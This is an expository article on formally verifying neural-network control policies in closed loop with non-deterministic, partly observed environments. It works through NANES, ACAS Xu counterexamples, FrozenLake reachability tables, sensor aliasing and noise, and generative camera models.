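# Model checking agents controlled by neural networks in partly observed, non-deterministic environments

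## Policies, environments and model checking

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every possible run of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and software whose behavior a person had specified. In many newer systems, a trained neural network makes the decisions instead. At each moment it receives a description of the world and outputs an action, such as a force on a cart or a turn for an aircraft. Nobody wrote the rule that the network follows, and its weights are hard to interpret. Model checking such a system involves treating the network and its environment as a single mathematical object and checking whether any run of that object breaks the requirement. This is harder when the network receives only part of the environment's state, or when the environment can respond to the same action in more than one way.

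### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step, a vector of numbers describes the state of the environment. The agent receives all or part of that state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine which states can come next, and the cycle repeats. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent receives to an action. A stateless policy uses only the current input, while a policy with memory can also use earlier ones.

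Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, give the small example of a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. The state is the cart's position p and velocity u. Each second, the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1 newton and applies it for that second. The next position is p + u + a/2 and the next velocity is u + a. If the new position would be beyond either end of the track, the cart stops at that end.

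The most important policies in this field are feed-forward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through layers of neurons in one direction only. Each neuron computes a number z by adding a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs. Neurons in the inner layers output max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), while those in the last layer usually output z itself. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay constant during verification.

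Suppose a neuron for the cart has weight 1 on the position, weight 0 on the velocity and bias −7. At position 4.5 and velocity 3, it computes z = 4.5 + 0 − 7 = −2.5 and outputs 0. At position 8, it computes z = 1 and outputs 1. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights but bias −8, and the output layer computes the force as 1 − 2a + 2b, where a and b are the outputs of the first and second neurons. This toy policy pushes forward with full force up to position 7, switches gradually from forward to backward between 7 and 8, and pushes backward with full force from 8 to the end of the track. The force is a linear function of the position on each of these three stretches. Every ReLU network is piecewise-linear in this way, though a large one can have an enormous number of pieces.

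### Checking every run

Model checking needs a formal description of what the system can do, usually a transition system. This consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that specifies which state can follow which. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from a standard textbook that also includes the actions and a list of the basic statements true in each state. A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the relation at every step. A temporal property is a requirement on runs, for instance that a collision never happens or that the agent reaches its goal within ten steps.

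For example, a cleaning robot might have three states: charging, working, and stranded with an empty battery. It starts in the charging state and always goes from there to working. After working, it heads back to the charger and either arrives or runs out of power on the way, so the next state is either charging or stranded. A stranded robot stays stranded. The property to check is that the robot never becomes stranded.

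The check starts from the charging state and adds every state that can follow it. The only one is working, so the check next adds every state that can follow working. These are charging, which is already on the list, and stranded, which is new and violates the property. The model checker stops and returns the run charging, working, stranded. This run is a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps from an initial state that breaks the property. An engineer can replay it to see where the system went wrong.

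Suppose the engineer then fits a larger battery, so that the robot always gets back to the charger. The relation no longer contains the step from working to stranded. The check now reaches charging and working, then stops because no step leads to a new state. Both states satisfy the property, so it holds in every run of any length, even though the check ended after a few steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking in general as an exhaustive exploration of all executions of a model, which either confirms that they all satisfy the specification or produces a trace that does not.

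The cart's states cannot be listed in this way, because its position and velocity are real numbers and so it has infinitely many states. The methods for neural policies therefore work with whole regions of states at once, which they describe by linear constraints. ReLU networks suit this approach because they are piecewise linear.

### Several outcomes, with and without probabilities

In a non-deterministic environment, an action taken in a given state can lead to any of a set of next states, and the model assigns them no probabilities. The original robot's trip home, for example, can end in two ways. A deterministic environment is the special case in which the set always has exactly one member. A property of all runs must hold whichever next states occur, so a single run that violates it is enough to refute it, however rare that run may be in practice.

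A probabilistic environment also specifies how likely each outcome is. The standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is the Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each next state given the current state and action. Suppose one trip home in a thousand fails, independently of the others. The chance that the robot completes 1,000 trips without a failure is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The non-deterministic model can't be used to calculate this figure. It shows only that the property fails, whether the failure rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

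The choice between a probabilistic and a non-deterministic model depends on what the engineer knows. A probabilistic model can distinguish tolerable risks from intolerable ones, but wrong probabilities give wrong answers. A non-deterministic model needs only a set that includes every possible outcome. The analysis is conservative, because the system fails the check if any outcome in the set leads to a violation, even one that the modeller included only as a precaution.

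### A single decision and a whole run

Much of the work on verifying neural networks is open-loop. It leaves out the environment and checks whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. In a closed loop, the action changes the state, the new state becomes the next input, and the requirement applies to the whole sequence.

The toy policy for the cart shows how much open-loop and closed-loop requirements can differ. The network satisfies a sensible open-loop requirement, which is that it brakes with full force at every position from 8 to 10, whatever the velocity. A closed-loop requirement is that the cart never runs into the end of the track when it starts at position 0 with velocity 0.

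| Second | Position | Velocity | Force chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | −1 |

At second 4 the network brakes as required, but the next position would be 8 + 4 − 0.5 = 11.5, so the cart hits the end. Braking was the best decision available, but earlier decisions had built up too much speed. An open-loop check of the braking zone cannot detect this fault.

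The same gap has appeared in a far more serious application, the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers proposed compressing its very large table of advisories by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, which choose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. These networks became a standard benchmark for open-loop verification. One well-known property is that they command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties do not prove the system safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft respond and on what the networks advise later.

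Bak and Tran combined the networks with equations of motion and searched backward from collisions for starting positions that lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. The search still found failures, usually in less than a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

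Bak and Tran kept the search manageable by rounding the states to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then replayed the counterexamples without rounding, and the failures remained. They also proved the rounded system safe for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but this does not establish that the original system is safe.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) use the same division to organise the current literature in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They call a method step-wise if it analyses a single evaluation of the policy, and multi-step if it reasons about trajectories. They note that a policy that is robust at every individual step can still become unsafe as small errors accumulate over a long run. Yet step-wise methods are much more mature, partly because existing network verifiers can handle them without a model of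 the environment. Only three methods in the survey's table are multi-step. One verifies safety certificates from control theory, another monitors the policy while it operates, and the third calculates with probabilities. Marzari and colleagues also report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, and their own comparison of tools uses open-loop tasks.

This imbalance reflects difficulty more than importance. A closed-loop check has to follow the policy through many decisions, and its result is only as reliable as the model of the environment. An open-loop check avoids both problems and is useful for finding individual bad decisions, but it cannot support a claim about what happens over a run.

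### Why test runs do not settle the matter

An alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures. One failure is enough to disprove a claim about all runs, but testing cannot prove such a claim, because the cart alone has infinitely many possible starting states and any finite number of tests leaves nearly all of them untried.

Tests can support a weaker claim about how often failures occur, although this too takes many episodes when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) write in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that at least 1/ε test episodes are needed to be confident that a policy fails less often than a rate ε. If the tolerable rate for a car is one crash in 100 million miles, the manufacturer has to test it for at least 100 million miles. In one of their experiments, a simulated humanoid had to stay on its feet. After 300,000 episodes of training, it still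 fell about once in every 110,000 episodes, so testers who ran several thousand episodes would most likely have seen no falls.

Directing the search makes testing much better at finding faults. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent and used it to select starting conditions. This cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from about 110,000 to 33. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses a learned model of the environment to predict where a trained agent will fail. Finding no faults this way, however, does not prove that no run will fail.

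To compare simulation with the backward search, Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes and the vertical gap between them closes. A batch contained 0.07 unsafe runs on average, or about seven in all 150 million simulations, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. Someone who had run a single batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe. In the failures that simulation found, the aircraft that the networks controlled never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found a failure at 964.

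In a non-deterministic environment, a simulator also has to pick one outcome at every step, and a model without probabilities does not specify how. Whatever rule the tester adopts may seldom or never select the harmful outcome.

### From deterministic environments to full temporal logic

Before 2018, research on verifying agents dealt mainly with agents that people had programmed, including BDI agents, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. At KR 2018, Akintunde and colleagues studied which states a neural agent and its environment can reach when run together in a closed loop, using stateless policies and deterministic, fully observable environments. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, AAAI 2019) moved to recurrent networks, which have memory, and let the agent observe only part of the state, but kept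 the environment deterministic. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, AAMAS 2020) let one action have several outcomes, so that runs branch, but returned to stateless policies and limited the properties to a fixed number of steps. Its model is called NANES, and a journal version has the same title (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021). *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, AAMAS 2025) combined memory, partial observation and non-determinism in systems of several agents. It also allowed all of linear temporal logic, including properties with no time limit, although no procedure can decide every such case.

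## Building a transition system from a neural policy and its environment

A person can write out the cleaning robot's transition system in a few lines. With a neural policy, an engineer instead starts from the network, a rule for how the environment responds to actions, and a region of starting states. Akintunde and colleagues define how to build a transition system from these three parts. They call their model a neural agent operating on a non-deterministic environment system (NANES).

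### The definitions

An environment state is a list of m real numbers, so the set S of states is a subset of R^m. An action is a list of n real numbers, so the set Act of actions is a subset of R^n. For the cart, m is 2 (position and velocity) and n is 1 (force).

The agent is a pair (Act, prot), where prot, short for "protocol", is the policy. It maps every state in S to exactly one action and consists of one ReLU network or a piecewise-linear combination of several. Its input is the whole state, since the definitions contain no observation function that would limit it to part of the state.

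The environment is a pair (S, t_E). Its transition function t_E takes a state s and an action a and returns the set t_E(s, a) of all possible next states. A NANES consists of an agent, an environment and a set I of initial states.

In the transition system, a state s' is a successor of s exactly when s' is in t_E(s, prot(s)). To compute the successors of s, one runs the network on s to get the action, then passes s and that action to t_E. The system's states are those reachable from I through these transitions. A path is an infinite sequence in which each state is followed by one of its successors, so to model a path that stops in a state, one makes that state its own only successor.

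When the cart is at position 2 and velocity 2, the toy policy applies a force of +1. In the original environment, t_E returns a single state, with position 4.5 and velocity 3. If a gust may reduce the new velocity by 0.5 in any second, t_E returns two states, (4.5, 3) and (4.5, 2.5). The policy applies +1 again in both, and after another second four states are possible: (8, 4), (8, 3.5), (7.5, 3.5) and (7.5, 3). The policy brakes with full force at position 8 but applies no force at 7.5.

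All branching comes from the environment. The agent has no state of its own, and prot returns one action for each environment state, so if t_E always returned a single state, every initial state would have exactly one run. The agent acts differently on different branches because the environment states on them differ.

The agent also therefore does the same thing whenever the environment returns to the same state. If a decision depends on an earlier event, the environment state must include a record of that event. For example, VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system that Akintunde and colleagues use as a test case, bases each advisory partly on the previous one, so the model stores the previous advisory as a number in the environment state. For policies with internal memory, Hosseini and colleagues define a path as a sequence of pairs, each containing an environment state and the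 agents' hidden states.

### What NANES takes from interpreted systems

The split between an agent with a protocol and an environment with a rule of evolution comes from interpreted systems, a general model of agents that Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out in their book *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). In an interpreted system, every agent has a local state, which holds all the information available to it, and a protocol that maps the local state to a set of permitted actions. The environment also has a state and a protocol. A global state combines the agents' local states with the environment's state, and a transition function maps the current global state and the actions of the agents and the environment to the next global state. The model also defines an agent as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every global state compatible with the agent's local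 state.

This approach is common in tools for multi-agent systems. According to *Software*, a page by the SAIL research group at Imperial College London, the group's model checker MCMAS has an input language inspired by interpreted systems and can also check claims about knowledge. Users write each agent's protocol in that language.

Like an interpreted system, NANES has an evolving environment and an agent that follows a protocol, but it uses a trained network instead of a written protocol. Its single agent has no local state, and the protocol permits exactly one action at a time. NANES represents uncertainty directly in t_E, whereas an interpreted system can represent it by permitting the environment several actions. NANES also leaves out knowledge, so its properties concern only the environment states along paths.

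### What the assumptions make possible

The definitions so far allow t_E to be any function, including ones that no algorithm could analyse. Akintunde and colleagues add restrictions so that a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can handle the system. Such a solver looks for real and whole-number values that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

The main restriction is that both the policy and the transition function must be piecewise-linear. A composition of piecewise-linear functions is piecewise-linear, so a finite set of linear constraints can describe a complete step from s through the network and the environment to s'. Binary variables select the piece that applies. A pair of states satisfies the constraints if and only if the system can move from the first state to the second in one step, so an exact method can avoid both false alarms and missed faults.

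ReLU networks meet this condition, but many policies do more than run one network. Often a network computes a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score, an operation called argmax. Suppose that for inputs x between 0 and 2, a network computes the scores x for action 1 and 3 − 2x for action 2. The agent takes action 1 when x > 3 − 2x, which simplifies to x > 1, and action 2 when x < 1. The choice is constant on each side of the boundary, which is the solution of a linear equation. With more inputs, the boundaries become lines or planes, and each comparison of two scores cuts the pieces into smaller ones. The number of pieces stays finite, so the policy is still piecewise-linear. At x = 1 the scores are equal, so the policy needs a rule to break the tie. An encoding that uses only "at least" and "at most" allows both actions there.

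A choice among several networks works in a similar way. VerticalCAS has nine piecewise-linear networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The state includes the previous advisory, so the policy uses only one network in any given state. The pieces of the whole policy are the pieces of all nine networks, which argmax then divides further.

The initial set I must also be described by linear constraints over real and integer variables. A finite description can then cover infinitely many starting states. For example, "position at least 0 and at most 1, velocity 0" describes every start in the first tenth of the cart's track. An integer variable can instead restrict the start to positions 0, 1 and 2. The set must include its boundary because MILP solvers do not support strict inequalities such as "position less than 1".

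Finally, there must be a number b, the branching factor, such that no state-action pair has more than b successors. It can be arbitrarily large, but it must be the same for the whole system. If a state x could lead to any whole number from 0 to x, for example, each state would have finitely many successors, but no single b would cover every state. With a fixed b, the modeller can replace t_E with b ordinary functions, t_1 to t_b, each of which returns one successor.

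That finite list matters for properties that combine claims about every successor with claims about some successor. A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. This makes it easy to search for one bad successor, but there is no direct way to require that every member of an infinite set is good. If there are at most b successors, the encoding can include a separate copy of the constraints for each.

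The number of reachable states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. From a single initial state, a system with b = 3 can reach up to 3^10 = 59,049 states at the tenth step, and up to 88,573 across steps 0 to 10 combined. If I is a region, each of its infinitely many points has its own tree of reachable states.

### FrozenLake, worked in full

A system with finitely many states shows the construction without any solver. FrozenLake is a grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice and tries to avoid holes. The version that illustrates NANES has nine tiles, numbered by row:

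| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (hole) |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 (hole) | 8 | 9 (goal) |

At each step the agent chooses left, right, up or down. It then moves in that direction or in one of the two directions at right angles to it. If the move would take it off the grid, it stays on its tile.

To fit the definitions, the model represents a tile as a list of nine numbers, with a 1 in the position of that tile and 0 everywhere else. It represents a direction the same way, with a list of four numbers. The transition function is piecewise-linear because each of the 9 × 4 = 36 combinations of tile and direction can be its own piece. The initial set contains only tile 1, and b is 3.

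The example policy chooses down on tiles 1, 6 and 9, right on tiles 5 and 8, left on tile 2, and up on tile 4. On tile 1, a move down leads to tile 4. A slip to the right leads to tile 2, and a slip to the left hits the edge, so the agent stays on tile 1. The successors of tile 1 are therefore 1, 2 and 4. The same method gives the successors of the other tiles.

| Tile | Chosen direction | Result of the chosen move | Results of the two slips | Successors |
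|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1 | 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 6 | 2, 8 | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 9 | 5, 6 | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | right | 9 | 5, 8 | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 | down | 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |

The reachable set starts with tile 1. The first step adds tiles 2 and 4, and the second adds tile 5, which can follow either of them. The third step adds 6 and 8, and the fourth adds 9. Tile 9 leads only to 8 and 9, so a fifth step adds nothing. The reachable set is {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9}. It contains neither hole, so under this policy the agent never falls in, no matter how it slips. What the policy would do on tiles 3 and 7 does not affect the result.

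On tiles 2 and 4, the agent heads back to the start even though its goal is tile 9. It can slip in any direction except backward, and tiles 2, 4, 6 and 8 each border one hole, so the only safe choice on these tiles is to head directly away from the hole. Changing just the decision on tile 2 to down, toward the goal, would make the system unsafe, because the agent could slip into the hole on tile 3.

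The shortest successful runs in the table take four steps, for example 1, 2, 5, 6, 9. The table also allows runs that never reach the goal, such as one where the agent slips left on tile 1 at every step and stays there forever. Because the model has no probabilities, this run counts as much as any other.

Reaching the goal, tile 9, does not end a run either. The transition function has no special case for this tile, so the agent can slip from there back to tile 8. For example, the agent may be at the goal after four steps and back on tile 8 after five. That run satisfies "the agent has reached the goal by step 5" but not "the agent is at the goal at step 5". For the two requirements to be equivalent, the modeller would have to make tile 9 lead only to itself.

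Tile 9 has two successors, while the other reachable tiles have three. For their verification procedure, Akintunde and colleagues want every pair of state and action to have exactly b successors. They add a number to each state, 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, and add invalid states where there are fewer than b successors. They also add "and the state is valid" to every basic statement in the property. This works for claims that some successor has a certain feature, but not for claims about all successors. For example, every real successor of tile 9 avoids the holes, but the rewritten property is false there because the extra state is invalid. A simpler solution is to let two of the functions t_1 to t_b return the same state. This happens naturally in FrozenLake, since on tile 9 the chosen move and one of the slips both leave the agent where it is.

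### Disturbances with a continuous range

On the ice, only three things can happen at each step, but a gust of wind can have any strength within a range. An action in wind therefore has infinitely many possible results, and no branching factor b is large enough. To stay within NANES, the modeller has to select finitely many values from the range and create one successor for each. Akintunde and colleagues do this for an aircraft pilot's choice of acceleration.

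A violation can lie between the selected values. Suppose a robot has to pass a post at sideways position 0.45, and it hits the post if it passes within 0.2 of it. The robot starts at sideways position 0, and a gust moves it to a position w between −1 and 1. The policy then moves the robot sideways away from the post by four times its distance from the post, but by no more than 1. This policy is piecewise-linear, and a small ReLU network can compute it.

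With the samples −1, 0 and 1, the robot passes at −2, −1 and 2, well clear of the post. Even with 21 samples, spaced 0.1 apart, none leads to a collision. The robot passes closest to the post, at a distance of 0.25, with the samples 0.4, from which it moves to 0.2, and 0.5, from which it moves to 0.7. But a gust of 0.45 puts the robot in line with the post, where the policy makes no sideways move, and the robot hits it. Every gust between 0.41 and 0.49 leads to a collision.

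A finer grid would find this fault, but any grid could miss others like it. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so if the network steers left on one side of an obstacle and right on the other, it must steer neither way at some point in between. The dangerous range around that point may be narrower than whatever grid spacing the modeller chooses.

Every sampled gust is a possible gust, so every run of the sampled model is also a run of the continuous one. If a sampled run breaks the requirement, the continuous model therefore breaks it too. If no sampled run breaks it, the result covers only the sampled gusts. Similarly, a good run in the sampled model proves a claim that some good run exists, but the absence of one doesn't rule out a good run under the gusts left out.

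Hosseini and colleagues avoid sampling by describing the transition relation with linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or". They set no limit on the number of successors a state can have. For the robot, the inequalities only constrain the position after the gust to be at least −1 and at most 1, so the solver can choose any gust in the range, including 0.45. This suits linear temporal logic, in which a property must hold on every path. The solver only has to find one sequence of gusts that causes a violation, so there is no need to encode the condition that all of infinitely many successors are good.

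Many environments involve curves that are not piecewise-linear, such as drag that grows with the square of the speed. Akintunde and colleagues note that piecewise-linear functions can approximate such curves as closely as one likes, and Hosseini and colleagues use this approach in experiments where the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions. But a close approximation still has some error. For example, if straight lines join the values of u² at speeds u = 0, 1 and 2, the approximation gives 2.5 at speed 1.5, while the true value is 2.25. A proof about the approximate system could miss a fault that depends on this difference.

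One remedy is to enclose the curve between two piecewise-linear functions. On this range, u² is never above the straight lines and never more than 0.25 below them. A model that allows every value in this band includes the real behavior, so a proof that all the model's runs are safe also covers the real system. However, the unknown error becomes non-determinism with a continuous range, which again does not fit a fixed b.

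*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses enclosures of this kind for systems that also have continuous disturbances. The next state is x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, where x is the current state, F gives the environment's own motion, u(x) is the network's output, the matrix B converts that output into its effect on the state, and δ is the length of a time step. The disturbance ε can be any member of a fixed set, so the next-state function returns a region. The method places lower and upper values for F on a grid of points and interpolates between them. It then replaces the resulting surfaces with simpler linear bounds to speed up the calculation, and splits the region into smaller parts where the bounds are too loose. The bounds contain every state that the real system can reach, but they can also contain states that it cannot reach. If they overlap an unsafe region,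 the method has to refine them or find an actual violating run to tell whether the fault is real.

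## What it means that the agent observes only part of the environment

Akintunde and colleagues describe the environments in NANES as partially observable, yet the policy they define receives the whole environment state. They put the partial observability into the transition function instead. An agent that can't observe everything can't predict exactly what its actions will do, which they represent by giving one action several possible outcomes.

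In effect, the modeller leaves hidden quantities out of the state. Suppose a robot on a line drifts one unit per step, always to the left or always to the right, depending on a slope it cannot sense. If the state includes the slope, a robot that starts at 0 is at −2 or 2 after two steps. If the state omits the slope and the robot can drift either way at every step, it can also be back at 0.

The model without the slope is conservative, because it contains every real run and some impossible ones. If the only danger is at position 0 after two steps, checking this model gives a false alarm. Dropping a hidden quantity is harmless when it can really take a new value at every step, as the slips on the ice do in FrozenLake.

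### Observation functions

In Hosseini and colleagues' definition, each agent has an observation function o that maps the environment state x to an observation o(x). The policy receives only o(x), but the properties to check still refer to x.

NANES already covers partial observation when the policy is stateless. Let prot be a policy that maps observations to actions, and define prot′(s) = prot(o(s)). The policy prot′ takes the whole state as input, but its action depends only on the observation o(s). If o and prot are piecewise-linear, so is prot′, which makes it a valid NANES policy. Each state s has the same set of successors in both descriptions, since t_E(s, prot(o(s))) = t_E(s, prot′(s)). The two transition systems are therefore identical and satisfy the same properties.

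For example, suppose the cart's only sensor measures the distance to the far end of the track, up to a maximum reading of 4. At position p the reading is r = min(10 − p, 4), which equals 4 − max(0, p − 6), so a single ReLU neuron can represent the sensor. The policy computes the force as 1 − 2·max(0, 3 − r) + 2·max(0, 2 − r). The force is 0 at position 7.5, where the reading is 2.5, and −1 at position 8, where the reading is 2. Substituting the formula for r gives the toy policy that ran the cart into the end of the track.

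That policy gave velocity a weight of 0, so it was equivalent to a policy that cannot observe velocity. A policy that observes velocity could brake at position 4.5 when the cart is moving at 3, stopping it at position 9, and still push forward from the same position when the cart is at rest. A stateless policy with only the distance sensor cannot do both.

The model checker's constraints describe both position and velocity, so it can find the crash even though the agent never receives the velocity. Checking a given policy is therefore the same kind of problem whether the agent observes all of the state or only part of it, although the sensor adds some constraints to the encoding.

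### Two tiles that look alike

When different states produce the same observation, which is called aliasing, a stateless policy must take the same action in all of them. Aliasing can make a safe policy impossible to carry out, as a variation on FrozenLake shows. The variation is a worked calculation, not one of Akintunde and colleagues' experiments.

If the agent cannot tell tile 2 from tile 4, the observation function adds together the second and fourth of the state's nine numbers and leaves the others unchanged. This function is linear, so the composition argument applies.

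The example policy goes left on tile 2 and up on tile 4, and both tiles are reachable from the start. With the new sensor it has to choose one direction for both:

| Direction on both tiles | Successors of tile 2 | Successors of tile 4 |
|---|---|---|
| left | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 7 (hole) |
| right | 2, 3 (hole), 5 | 1, 5, 7 (hole) |
| up | 1, 2, 3 (hole) | 1, 4, 5 |
| down | 1, 3 (hole), 5 | 4, 5, 7 (hole) |

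The only safe direction is left on tile 2 and up on tile 4. Because the agent must make the same choice on both tiles, it can stay safe only by avoiding at least one of them.

One policy that does this goes left on tile 1, up on tiles 2 and 4, down on tiles 5, 6 and 9, and right on tile 8. Going left on tile 1 is useful even though the agent bumps into the edge, because a slip can then take it to tile 4 but never to tile 2. The reachable tiles have the following successors.

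| Tile | Chosen direction | Result of the chosen move | Results of the two slips | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| 4 | up | 1 | 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | down | 8 | 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 9 | 5, 6 | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | right | 9 | 5, 8 | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 | down | 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |

The reachable set is {1, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9}. It excludes both holes and tile 2, where going up would be dangerous. The shortest route to the goal still takes four steps. On tile 5, down is now the only acceptable direction, because each of the others can lead to tile 2.

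A policy with memory could choose different actions for the same observation. If the agent chooses right on tile 5 and then receives the ambiguous observation, it must be on tile 2, because that move cannot lead to tile 4. An agent that remembers its last observation and action can therefore go left.

### Checking a policy and finding one

Each check in this example takes a few lines, whether or not tiles look alike, but finding a safe policy takes more work. Outside the holes, the agent has six different observations and can choose any of four directions for each, which makes 4^6 = 4,096 stateless policies. Only eight are safe. Four go left on tile 1 and avoid tile 2, and the other four are their mirror images, which go up on tile 1 and avoid tile 4. Within each group, the policies differ only in their choice on the goal tile, where every direction is safe.

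A computer can try all 4,096 policies, but this approach fails if the policy may use the agent's whole history and there is no time limit. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon study this problem for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the environment has known probabilities and the agent receives only observations. They prove that, even when the environment has finitely many states, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

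The proof builds on an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and move at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. The result is that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an automaton accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that receives no useful observations faces the same problem, with actions in place of symbols. It can always try a longer plan, and no general rule determines when to stop searching.

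The undecidability comes from the search over plans. A given stateless policy leaves no choices open in a finite POMDP, so the two together form a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. One can then calculate the chance of success by solving linear equations.

Whether a search must end also depends on whether the environment has probabilities. In a finite environment without them, an agent's information about its position is the set of states it might be in. With nine tiles there are 511 non-empty sets, so a search over them must end. Jussi Rintanen analyses this kind of planning in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, including plans that have to keep a property true forever. The argument does not carry over to real-valued states, which have infinitely many such sets.

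Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, search for policies in continuous environments that the agent perceives through a neural network. The network assigns each environment state to one of finitely many classes, called percepts. The agent chooses its actions based on the percepts and a small amount of stored information. In their parking example, a car moves in a 4-by-4 square, and a network with 14 hidden ReLU neurons estimates which of 16 grid cells the car is in. Yan and colleagues calculated exactly which positions produce each percept and found that the trained network divides the square into 62 polygons, whereas a perfect network would divide it into the 16 cells.

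The car cannot distinguish positions that give the same percept, which is aliasing over a continuous range of positions. The method tracks a probability distribution over the possible positions and calculates lower and upper bounds on the best achievable reward. It discounts later rewards, because the undiscounted problem is undecidable even with finitely many states. Each experiment took less than an hour, with networks of at most 16 hidden neurons.

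One of these experiments also shows why a policy found in this way still needs checking. The car earned a reward of 1,000 for parking. When the penalty for hitting an obstacle was also 1,000, the method produced a policy that could drive through the obstacle, because later rewards made up for the collision. When the penalty was 5,000, all the paths that Yan and colleagues generated avoided the obstacle. The car also earned the parking reward whenever it perceived itself to be in the right cell, even if it was mistaken. A temporal property about the car's actual position would not have this loophole.

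The same group added an opponent in a second model, presented in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023). One agent relies on neural perception, while the other has full information. The paper applies the model to a vehicle meeting a pedestrian and to a pursuit.

### Noisy sensors

An observation function returns the same reading whenever the environment is in the same state, but a real sensor's readings can vary. To include this noise, the modeller extends the environment state s with the sensor error e. The policy then computes prot(o(s) + e), which is still piecewise-linear in the enlarged state (s, e).

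A badly calibrated sensor may have an unknown error e that stays constant throughout a run. Each step then copies e unchanged, and the initial set contains every value e might have, such as all numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. This adds no branching, so NANES can handle a continuous range of calibration errors. If the error can change at every reading, the environment has to choose a new e at each step. This multiplies the number of successors by the number of possible errors, so a continuous range again exceeds any fixed branching factor.

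In FrozenLake, sensor noise can make a safe policy unsafe. Suppose the agent can usually tell tiles 2 and 4 apart, but its sensor may report either number on either tile. Each state is now a pair, the true tile and the reported one. If the agent goes down from tile 1, it can stay on tile 1, or reach tile 2 or tile 4 with either report, so there are five successors instead of three. Under the original policy, the agent can now slip from tile 1 to tile 2, receive the report "tile 4", go up as the policy prescribes for tile 4, and slip into the hole on tile 3. The policy designed for aliased tiles remains safe because it takes the same action for both reports.

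### Cameras

A camera is also an observation function, but nobody can write a usable formula for it because the image depends on light, weather and the whole surrounding scene. It is equally hard to specify the set of images a verifier should consider. For a taxiing aircraft, this would mean describing every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two extra numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a painted dash on the centreline is visible. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues connected this generator to the controller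 to obtain one network with four inputs instead of 128. This is the composition prot(o(s)) again, with the latent variables adding non-determinism.

The analysis divided the state space into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering angles possible in each, and followed the cells forward in time. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it is near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. If it starts near the edge with its nose pointing outward, the analysis could not rule out that it leaves the runway.

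These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. One generator that Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have ignored every view of a dash. They found this problem by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce, and they used a better generator for the proof. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables because extreme values produced distorted images. By their measure, this reduced coverage only slightly, but the measure relies on training images, so it cannot detect conditions missing from the training data.

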